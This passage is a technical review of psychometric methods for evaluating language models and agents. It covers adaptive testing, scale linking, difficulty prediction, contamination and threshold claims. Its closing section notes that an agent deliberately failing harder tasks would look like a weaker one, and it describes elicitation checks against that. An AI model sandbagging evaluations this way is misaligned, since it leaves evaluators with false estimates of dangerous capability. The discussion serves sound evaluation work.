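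A less reliable rule ends the test when the ability estimate stops changing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models*, tested ten models on a bank of 488 formal mathematics theorems. In each round, a model made 128 attempts at each of five theorems, and the test ended once its ability score had changed by less than 0.01 for ten consecutive rounds. The tests used between 55 and 195 theorems, on average 76% fewer than the full bank, and ranked the models in the same order as their pass rates on the full bank, except for one pair.

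The update formula allows a change of at most 0.02 per round, on a scale where difficulties run from 0 to 1. A test can therefore stop because its updates are small, even though the score is still far from settled. The difficulty values are also rough estimates. An IRT fit to the four calibration models worked poorly, so the team calculated difficulty directly from those models' success rates. The same four models were also among the ten tested.

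An evaluator without a calibrated item bank can still decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) develops Bayesian rules for deciding during an evaluation whether there is enough data on single items or groups of items. These rules shorten an evaluation without choosing which tasks to run, so they suit a new benchmark.

### How much adaptive choice saves on question sets

Reported savings often exceed 90%, but most of the saving comes from accepting a less precise result. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 38 models all 2,815 questions in a medical exam bank and, separately, an adaptive test that stopped once the standard error fell to about 0.3. The adaptive test averaged 37 questions, and its ability estimates correlated with the full-bank estimates at 0.988. The average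 time per model fell from almost seven hours to eight minutes.

In simulations of the same bank, adaptive choice needed an average of 58 questions to reach a standard error of 0.316, and random choice needed 89. Most of the saving therefore came from accepting that standard error, which reduced the test from 2,815 questions to 89. Choosing questions adaptively reduced it by about another third, to 58.

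Unlike scientific-agent benchmarks, the bank was calibrated on data from more than 40,000 medical students and is large enough to contain many highly discriminating questions. Its discriminations average 1.01. At that level, a test would need 36 questions even with a standard normal prior and every question's difficulty perfectly matched to the model's ability. Some tests ended after 23 questions, so they must have relied on questions with discriminations of around 1.25 or more, which a small bank with uncertain discriminations can't supply dependably. Even this bank ran short of hard questions. The strongest model, OpenAI's o1, needed 73 questions because its estimated ability was 2.42 and the hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44.

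Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. This is hard to reconcile with a standard error of about 0.3. Many neighbours in the ranking differ by less than 0.05 in full-bank ability, so some of them should have changed places by chance.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) compared three methods to separate the effect of IRT scoring from that of adaptive choice. The methods were plain accuracy on random questions, IRT ability from random questions, and IRT ability from adaptively chosen questions. They fitted a 2PL model to results from 102 language models and tested checkpoints from the training of six other models on six benchmarks. With 100 questions, the three methods gave the following averages, where lower is better in both columns.

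| Method | Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark | Fluctuation between successive versions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random questions | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| IRT ability, random questions | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| IRT ability, adaptive questions | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in predicting ranks comes from IRT scoring, which doesn't require an adaptive test. Adaptive choice mainly makes the estimates steadier, which helps a developer who tests the same model every few days tell whether a small change is real. In one training run, the number of questions needed for a given precision rose from about 20 at the start to more than 80 midway, so no single fixed length would have suited the whole run.

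Li and colleagues tested their method on several hundred models per benchmark that they had left out of the calibration. On HellaSwag, reaching the target standard error of 0.1 required 41 of the 5,600 questions. The resulting ability estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. This is a clear improvement, but if the standard error were really 0.1, the average error would be only about 0.08. The error was similarly larger than expected on WinoGrande, but not on TruthfulQA. It was also larger for newer models. On ARC, it was 0.084 for a random selection of models and 0.126 for models released after those in the calibration data.

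*Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical review, points out that responses in an adaptive test are no longer conditionally independent, because earlier results determine which items come later. The likelihood keeps its usual form, but the usual justification for the standard error no longer applies directly, especially in a short test. An analyst can check the standard error by simulating a few hundred complete adaptive tests from the fitted bank at a known ability and measuring how much the final estimates vary.

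Balkır and colleagues compared their adaptive ranking with a fixed set of the most discriminating items at the same cost. They used nine combinations of dataset and metric, all with continuous scores. Each test ranked four models using a bank calibrated on 17 others. The average τ was 0.75 for the adaptive test, 0.71 for the fixed set and 0.62 for random choice. The adaptive test and the fixed set each won four of the nine comparisons.

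The difference was larger when the models came from families missing from the calibration data, with averages of 0.76, 0.63 and 0.58. In two of these nine cases, the fixed set ranked the new models in roughly reverse order. The comparison had only three new models, but it suggests an adaptive test is safer when the next agent may differ from earlier ones.

In the same study, adaptive testing saved more than the cost of calibrating a dataset only after about 70 model evaluations. Few scientific benchmarks will be run on that many agents, so adaptive testing makes financial sense mainly where a public leaderboard already supplies the calibration runs.

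### Adaptive tests of agents

The closest evidence for scientific work comes from She and Lin, whose agent answers questions by retrieving and analysing data with tools. They tried fixed question sets and two adaptive methods on the 519-question benchmark. One adaptive method used the Rasch model. The other used a 2PL with several abilities and chose the question that most reduced the joint uncertainty about them, which favours questions about abilities the test has not yet covered well. Both methods used the model's predictions for the unasked questions.

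The table gives the average error in the predicted full score, in percentage points. The fixed set is the one spread over difficulty.

| Questions run | Random | Fixed set | Adaptive, Rasch | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

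The adaptive test with several abilities had the lowest error of the methods in the table at every length, though at 50 questions a different fixed set, based on clusters, did very slightly better, with an error of 2.77. The Rasch version was worse than random choice for tests of up to 75 questions, and it beat the table's fixed set only from 200 questions on. This is probably because different versions of the agent are good at different kinds of question. A Rasch test chooses questions by difficulty alone, so a short one can easily miss a kind of question on which the new version has changed.

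Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, got worse results from multidimensional models than from models with one ability per benchmark. The two studies differ in many ways, so it isn't clear why. She and Lin had many runs of closely related agents on a mixed benchmark, which may have made the separate abilities easier to estimate. Their 287 calibration runs are also about ten times as many as most scientific-agent benchmarks have. With 25 agents, an evaluator would probably have to use the Rasch version, and She and Lin's results suggest that a fixed set of tasks spread over difficulty is the better choice for short tests.

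She and Lin deployed fixed sets of questions even though the best adaptive test was more accurate. Their evaluation system runs questions in parallel, and a fixed set lets developers compare two versions of the agent question by question and know in advance how much work a test will involve. They tested transfer to other agents only for the fixed sets, so nobody knows whether the adaptive test's accuracy advantage would carry over.

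Adaptive choice did better on software tasks. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, used 107 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 65 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They predicted each agent's full score with a 2PL model, using reference data that excluded all agents of the same model family. With five tasks, adaptive choice reduced the average error from 8.8 to 6.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and from 9.7 to 6.7 on Terminal-Bench. With 20 tasks, it reduced the error from 4.8 to 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and from 5.2 to 3.9 on Terminal-Bench.

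These panels are larger than most scientific ones, and the study did not compare adaptive selection with a fixed set of tasks. Still, it shows that a one-ability model can guide a short agentic test when the calibration data are good.

Johnson and Helm also extracted more information from each run by having a language model summarise its log under six task-specific headings, then comparing the new agent's summaries with those of earlier agents. Combining this comparison with the 2PL lowered the error from 6.2 points to 4.8 with five adaptively chosen SWE-bench tasks, but made no difference with 20. When a run takes hours, summarising its log takes little time by comparison.

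### Batches and costs

Fifteen eight-hour tasks take five days if each choice must wait for the previous result, but only one day if they run in three batches of five, with the tasks in each batch run in parallel. The first batch should cover the plausible range of ability. Suppose its five Rasch tasks have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the agent passes four. The agent's estimated ability is then 1.9, with a standard error of 1.3, so a sensible second batch would have difficulties from about 1 to 3. Batching wastes a few runs on tasks that turn out too easy, but even two batches can direct most of the test towards the agent's level.

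Tasks also differ in cost, and the most informative task may not provide the most information per dollar. If one task provides information of 0.25 for $40 and another provides 0.20 for $5, the second provides more than six times as much per dollar. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) adds a cost term to the selection rule and reports good ability estimates with token costs about ten times lower. But cheap tasks tend to be short, so an unrestricted rule of this kind could leave out the long projects that a research benchmark is meant to test. The evaluator should reserve part of the budget for them.

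### Noisy runs and wrong difficulties

If an agent fails an early task through bad luck, the next tasks it gets will be too easy. Later results correct the estimate of its ability, but a test of ten tasks leaves few results for this. Repeating a task reduces the effect of luck, but it takes the place of a new task.

Whether to rerun a task or give a new one depends on which tasks remain in the bank. Suppose an agent's performance on a particular task is typically one unit of ability better or worse than its overall ability predicts. Three runs of a perfectly matched task then provide information of about 0.43. Three new tasks with difficulties one unit from the agent's ability provide about 0.49, and three that are two units away provide 0.29. New tasks are better until the nearest ones are about 1.3 units away. In the evenly spaced bank of 45 tasks, an average agent reaches that point after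 about 19 tasks.

Errors in the calibrated parameters are harder to deal with, because selecting by information in a 2PL bank favors tasks whose discrimination was overestimated. Twelve tasks with an estimated discrimination of 2 seem to give a standard error of 0.3, but if their true discrimination is 1, they contain only enough information for a standard error of 0.58. *Item Response Theory* mentions a multistage method that Chang and Ying proposed in 1999 to improve the early choices by saving the most discriminating items until the ability estimate is good enough to use them well. With a small panel, a Rasch bank is simpler and avoids favoring tasks with overestimated discriminations.

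With a Rasch bank, a faulty task that half the agents pass looks ideal for testing an average agent. The 2PL gives such tasks a low discrimination, so adaptive selection avoids them. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests on MMLU, sets of 100 adaptively chosen questions contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in random sets. An evaluator using a Rasch bank should therefore remove faulty tasks before the test begins.

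An agent stronger than the calibration panel soon reaches the tasks that no earlier agent solved. As Hofmann and colleagues note, these tasks all have the same maximum difficulty, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. The evaluator should recalibrate the bank as soon as a few strong agents have attempted these tasks.

### Keeping the content balanced

If every task matches the agent's ability, every agent passes about half of its tasks, and the pass rate no longer shows which agent is better. In Johnson and Helm's results, the raw pass rate on 20 adaptively chosen Terminal-Bench tasks missed the full score by 13.2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.3 for 20 random tasks. Reports of adaptive tests should therefore give the estimated ability, or a full score predicted from it, and leave out the raw pass rate. *Are We Testing Too Much?* also warns that scores from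 adaptive subsets depend on a suitable correction.

That correction doesn't restore content that the test skipped. If a benchmark's chemistry tasks are harder than its biology tasks, a strong agent may get only chemistry tasks and a weak one only biology tasks. Comparing their scores then depends entirely on the assumption that a single ability underlies performance in both subjects.

Adaptive tests usually use quotas to balance content. A 12-task test of a benchmark with three equally important fields could require four tasks from each, with the algorithm choosing the best-matched task within the field whose turn it is. A second quota could allow only one task per source paper, which also limits local dependence. Quotas reduce precision, but often only slightly, because a task's information falls off slowly while its difficulty is within a unit of the agent's ability. Li and colleagues recommend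 such quotas, though their published algorithm has none.

Randomised choice keeps the test from reusing the same few tasks, which would make them easy to train on. Li and colleagues picked at random from the five most informative questions, and on average each question went to fewer than 12% of the models. In a bank of 45 tasks with quotas, the five most informative candidates may include some that provide little information, so it is safer to choose at random among tasks whose difficulty is within one unit of the current ability estimate.

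A few tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark also help check the item bank. If the model predicts that an agent will pass four of ten random tasks and the agent passes nine, the difficulty estimates are probably out of date or the agent has seen the answers. Either way, a full run is needed to confirm the adaptive estimate.

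## Using the scale for new tasks, newer agents and other sciences

A calibrated task set soon goes out of date because stronger agents appear and some answers leak. Evaluators then want to add tasks, test newer agents or move to another science while keeping new scores comparable with old ones.

### Linking two scales

Each IRT fit has its own zero, usually at the average ability of the agents tested, so analysts can't directly compare difficulties from two separate fits. Linking puts both sets of difficulties on one scale by using anchors, which are tasks or agents that appear in both fits.

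Suppose one laboratory has calibrated a set of tasks, and a second laboratory calibrates a new set on a weaker panel of agents. The second laboratory also runs five of the first laboratory's tasks, A to E, as anchors. These anchors look harder on the second laboratory's scale because its agents are weaker.

| Anchor | Difficulty, first scale | Difficulty, second scale | Difference | Difference if E leaked |
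|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| E | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 | −1.8 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The anchors are 0.8 harder on average on the second scale, so we subtract 0.8 from every difficulty and ability on that scale. A new task's difficulty moves from 1.5 to 0.7, and an agent's ability moves from 0.3 to −0.5. Predictions within the second set stay the same because they depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty.

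In the last column, the answer to task E went online before developers trained the second panel's models. Task E now looks easy, with a difficulty of −0.2 instead of 2.3, and the average difference falls to 0.3. Correcting by only 0.3 places all the new tasks and agents 0.5 too high on the first scale. An agent with a 38% chance of passing some old task would appear to have a 50% chance. The median difference is 0.8 with or without the leak, so it is the safer choice, though it would also fail if three of the five anchors had leaked.

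Five anchors are also too few for a precise link. With 25 agents in each panel, each difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.4, so the average of five differences has a standard error of about 0.25. Reducing this to 0.1 takes 32 anchors.

A 2PL link needs a second constant, because the two fits may also differ in the size of their units. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) gives an example in which a shift alone isn't enough. It compares two versions of Time Horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If the versions differed only by a shift on the logarithmic scale, the slope relating them would be 1, but it stayed between 1.13 and 1.28 when the analysis left out any one system. Detecting a 10% departure from a pure shift would take about 23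 to 31 systems shared by both versions. The paper recommends choosing these systems in advance from different model families and the whole range of scores.

Linking sets of tasks through shared agents is often easier than linking them through shared tasks. People taking exams can rarely answer every question, but an evaluator can rerun a model on as many tasks as the budget allows. Li and colleagues divided their question banks into parts, calibrated each part separately, and aligned the parts using the same models' results on all of them. The agent's model version, scaffold and limits must stay the same across runs. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) note that developers update models weekly or even continuously, so a reference panel should include open-weight models that the evaluator can store.

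A reference panel can also extend a scale upwards. When a model is too strong for the existing items, the method in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* generates harder items and calibrates them on such a panel. This works only if some panel members can pass the new items.

For benchmarks that publish only total scores, *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits each benchmark with a curve relating its scores to a shared ability scale. Because every curve rises with ability, the method assumes that models rank in the same order on every benchmark, unless the analyst adds a correction for particular tasks.

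### Predicting difficulty before any runs

Calibrating 100 candidate tasks on ten agents takes 1,000 runs. To avoid this, some researchers predict difficulty from the contents of a task. *Agent psychometrics* does this for software tasks in four steps:

1. Fit a 1PL model to tasks that agents have already attempted.
2. Turn each task's problem statement, code repository, reference solution and tests into numbers. One way is to have a language model grade the task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy a solution is to check. Another is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text.
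3. Fit a regression that predicts the difficulties from these numbers, with a penalty on large weights so that it doesn't fit noise.
4. Apply the regression to a new task, and combine the predicted difficulty with an agent's known ability to get its chance of success.

The table shows how well this worked with the graded features. The scores are AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5. The baseline uses only past success rates. The last column comes from an IRT model fitted to all the results, including the ones being predicted, so its scores are an upper limit.

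| What was new | Benchmark | Baseline | Predicted difficulty | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO (program optimization) | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

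For unseen tasks, combining the grades with embeddings gave AUCs from 0.763 to 0.841. Adding the repository, solution and tests to the problem statement raised the AUC from 0.786 to 0.845 on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 0.789 to 0.799 on Terminal-Bench. For a scientific task, the reference analysis and grading script are probably worth including too.

These AUCs make the difficulty predictions look better than they are, because part of each score comes from knowing which agents are strong. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* shows this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including MLE-bench, RE-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806. The paper's highest AUC, 0.937, comes from testing the IRT model on the same results used to fit it. It shows that a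 1PL model describes those results well, but it is not evidence about new tasks.

A fairer test is the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulties within a benchmark. The paper's predictions use embeddings, the structure of the task description, and entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about each next word in a piece of reasoning about the task. The correlation was 0.399 for unseen tasks and 0.225 for tasks from unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.086 and 0.101 using only the length of the task description. Truong and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.77 for school reading questions.

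A correlation of 0.4 narrows the range of plausible difficulties only a little. If difficulties in a benchmark have a standard deviation of 1, the prediction reduces the uncertainty to 0.92. Running a single well-matched agent on the task once would reduce it slightly more, to 0.89. But a prediction takes far less time and compute than an hours-long run, so it is reasonable to use predictions to choose which of several hundred draft tasks to try first.

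The predictions also can't place a new benchmark on an existing scale. They give a task's difficulty relative to other tasks in its own benchmark, so a very hard benchmark and a very easy one would both have an average predicted difficulty of zero. Finding a benchmark's overall difficulty still requires shared agents or tasks.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this problem by rating what each task demands. A language model rates each task from 0 to 5 or more on 18 written rubrics, which cover demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings don't depend on which AI models have attempted the task. Zhou and colleagues used them to predict the results of 15 language models better than methods based on embeddings or fine-tuning did, especially on new benchmarks. Their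 study covers benchmark questions, so it is an open question whether such ratings can also predict the results of long agent runs.

### Difficulty and human completion time

Difficulty is easier to interpret in hours of human work than in the model's own units. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted a 2PL model to results from several agent benchmarks and compared the difficulties with human completion times for METR's 170 tasks, which range from single computer actions to the research-engineering tasks of RE-Bench. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so an eight-hour task is about 2.6 units harder than a one-hour task.

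The relation also held on tasks outside METR's set. For 92.3% of the tasks tested in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the time predicted from difficulty was between half and twice the time of the first human team to solve the task, though the R² was only 0.45. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* found a weaker link on a larger set of 1,676 tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.42 between predicted and actual times. One likely reason for the difference is that METR's tasks range from very short to very long, and ranking a mouse click against a day's work is easier than ranking ten half-day tasks.

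Nearly all the human times in these studies are for software, cybersecurity and machine-learning work. In laboratory sciences, a task may take a person a week because a simulation runs slowly, which doesn't make it hard for an agent. An evaluator should therefore collect human times for a few dozen tasks in the new field and check the relation between human time and difficulty for agents before using it.

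The relation gives a sense of how quickly a bank of tasks becomes easier for the best agents. Liu and colleagues estimated that the length of task the best models can complete half the time doubles about every six months. Under the relation, that is a gain of 0.85 units of ability every six months, or 1.7 a year. If the best agent today passes a task half the time, the best agent a year from now would pass it about 85% of the time.

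### Tasks that favour some agents

Linking assumes that an anchor is equally difficult for both panels after accounting for ability. A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) when agents of equal ability from different groups have different chances of success on it. The groups might be model families, agents from before and after a given date, or models with different training. A difference in average ability between the groups is not DIF, because θ already accounts for it.

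Tools specific to one science are a likely reason for a task's difficulty to differ between groups of agents. Suppose some agents' scaffolds include a package for solving crystal structures and others don't. At θ = 0, agents with the package pass a crystallography task 70% of the time and agents without it pass 40% of the time. The task's difficulty is then −0.85 for the first group and 0.41 for the second, and fitting both groups together gives a value in between that is wrong for both.

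Contamination causes differential item functioning (DIF) between older and newer agents. If a paper's results appear online in 2025, models trained later may already know the answer to an item based on that paper, while earlier models of the same ability have to work it out. An agent that has memorised the answer can pass the item whatever its ability, so a leak helps weak agents most.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses a test for DIF that would also work for groups of agents:

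1. Fit a 1PL model to each group separately.
2. Choose anchor tasks that are probably equally hard for both groups, and use them to link the scales.
3. For every other task, subtract one group's difficulty from the other's and divide by the standard error of the difference.
4. Flag the tasks with large values, using a stricter cutoff than usual because there are many comparisons.

With 12 agents in each group, the estimated difference in a task's difficulty between the groups has a standard error of at least 0.82. A task would have to be about 1.6 units harder for one group, equivalent to the gap between pass rates of 50% and 83%, to be flagged even at the ordinary cutoff. With panels this small, it is better to test a set of tasks together. For example, to look for contamination, an evaluator can estimate a new agent's ability once from old public tasks and once from unpublished tasks on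 the same scale. If the estimates are 1.8 and 0.9, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4, the gap is 1.8 standard errors, which is enough to justify reading the logs.

Another possible sign of contamination is that agents find a task much easier than its contents suggest. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* gives two examples, both SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had already audited. A task with missing instructions was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted, and a task with evidence of contamination was 0.56 standard deviations easier. But if the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty is only 0.4, more than a quarter of ordinary tasks would also be at least that much easier than predicted.

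The largest study of DIF between model families, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), covers question sets. It used results from thousands of models in five families, such as Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks. Zheng and Yang kept the half of each benchmark with the least DIF, weighted it to preserve the mix of topics and difficulty, and used it to score models from developers whose results had not been used to choose the questions. Overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% when the half was chosen at random. On the fifth benchmark, the two rates were about the same.

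DIF therefore matters most for close comparisons. No family gained on every benchmark, and a search for the kinds of content that caused the differences found none that held up. Zheng and Yang also warn that a difference between families may be a real difference in some other ability, so, unlike a leaked answer, it doesn't justify removing a task.

### Transfer across languages, content areas and sciences

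A test has measurement invariance if its items work the same way in every group, so that an agent's expected result depends only on its ability. *Position* (2025), which argues against testing AI with human tests, calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. A statement such as "this agent is as good as a doctoral student" compares agents with humans, so it also requires measurement invariance.

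Translation is a useful test because the questions are meant to stay the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fitted separate models to school mathematics problems in 11 languages and to MMLU questions in seven. Under the 1PL, difficulties correlated at about 0.5 on average between pairs of languages. Discriminations correlated at only about 0.1. After linking, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions tested differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shift was 1.14 units for the mathematics problems and 1.50 for MMLU.

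Question sets chosen in one language could still rank models in another, particularly when they were chosen by difficulty alone, as in the 1PL. On MMLU, for models left out of the fit, the rank correlation with full scores in the other language was 0.877 using the 1PL, 0.777 using the 2PL and 0.729 using the 3PL. This is another reason to prefer the 1PL when a scale will be used in a new setting.

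*LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) tested how well predictions transfer between content areas, using 11 sets of questions that included mathematics and factual recall. Shang and colleagues learned how question text relates to success in one set and applied the result to another. Predictions of which models would pass a given question transferred fairly well between some sets, but predictions of which questions a given model would pass were often close to chance. Typical AUCs must be lower than the reported ones, which are the 90th percentile in each comparison. Shang and colleagues conclude that such predictions can't replace direct testing.

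The evidence on transfer between sciences is more limited. In the translation study, science and medical questions kept their difficulty across languages better than other questions, with average correlations of 0.59 and 0.49. The study compares translations of the same question, so it doesn't show whether a scale built on physics tasks works for chemistry. The closest evidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where models' rankings in different subjects agreed less than a single ability would imply. None of these studies calibrates agentic tasks in one science and then tests the scale in another.

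Linking two sciences is also harder than linking two sets of tasks in the same science. A chemistry task can't serve as a biology task, so the anchors have to be agents. This requires assuming that the agents are, on average, equally able in both sciences. A linked scale can therefore show that one agent is better than another at chemistry, but not that agents as a group are worse at chemistry than at biology.

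An evaluator can still check whether gaps between agents carry over to the new science, for example by running ten agents from different developers on 20 of its tasks and comparing each agent's ability estimates in the new and old sciences. If those estimates have errors of 0.5 and 0.3, the difference between them would vary by about 0.6 from agent to agent through error alone. A much larger spread would mean that agents need a separate ability estimate for the new science.

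### Claims that an agent is below a threshold

Evaluators sometimes want to know whether an agent falls below some ability threshold in a new field, such as whether it still can't plan a chemical synthesis without help. To conclude that it does, they need tasks with difficulties near the threshold, an upper confidence limit on the agent's ability that is below the threshold, evidence that the scale transfers to the new field, and evidence that they tested the agent at full strength. IRT can supply the confidence limit and show whether the tasks are close enough to the threshold. It can also help test transfer once there are runs in the new field, but it can't establish that the agent was at full strength.

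Suppose the threshold is an ability of 2. Ten tasks with a difficulty of 5 would be a poor test, because an agent exactly at the threshold would fail all ten 62% of the time. If the tasks had a difficulty of 2, the agent would fail all ten about once in a thousand tests.

The upper limit is the estimated ability plus 1.645 standard errors. If the agent's true ability were at the threshold, this limit would fall below the threshold only about 5% of the time. The table applies the rule to 20 tasks with a difficulty of 2. The last column also includes the standard error of 0.25 from the five-anchor link.

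| Tasks passed | Estimated ability | Upper limit, test error only | Upper limit, with link error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 1.96 | 2.06 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 2.15 | 2.26 |

An agent that passes six tasks is below the threshold if the link is exact, but this conclusion no longer holds once the limit includes the link error. Adding tasks reduces the test error but not the link error. Errors in the difficulties of individual tasks matter less because they partly average out.

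Calibrating tasks near a threshold is hardest when no agent has reached it, and Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved. The difficulty of such tasks can instead be estimated from human completion times. By the relation in *BRIDGE*, a task that takes an expert 40 hours should be about two units harder than one that takes eight. But nobody has checked this relation in the new field, or perhaps over this range of times, so the threshold itself becomes uncertain. Where possible, it is better to define the threshold by a set of tasks that experts in the field consider sufficient evidence of the skill, and to test the agent on those.

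Without runs in the new field, the margin has to be much wider. In the earlier example of plotting and model training, an agent's two abilities typically differed by 0.63. If abilities in two sciences differed as much, an ability measured in the old science with a standard error of 0.3 would predict ability in the new one with a standard error of 0.70. The estimate would have to be at least 1.15 below the threshold, even if the link between the two sciences were exact.

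A poor test setup can lower an agent's score by more than any of these margins. On the repaired CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4's results differed by nearly three units between two scaffolds. An evaluator who had tried only the weaker scaffold would have reported a low ability with a small standard error. Short time limits and refusals scored as failures have a similar effect. Refusals are likely in fields with dangerous applications.

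The pattern of results sometimes reveals such problems. An agent that passes tasks with a difficulty of 2 but fails many with a difficulty of −1 doesn't fit the IRT model, and its logs may contain refusals or crashes. But an agent that deliberately failed everything above a certain difficulty would look just like a weaker agent. To check that an agent is performing at full strength, the evaluator has to try several scaffolds, allow more time and attempts, and train the agent's underlying model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. To claim that an agent is below a threshold, the evaluator should use the highest ability estimate from these trials. This choice tends to overstate ability, which is the safer error here.
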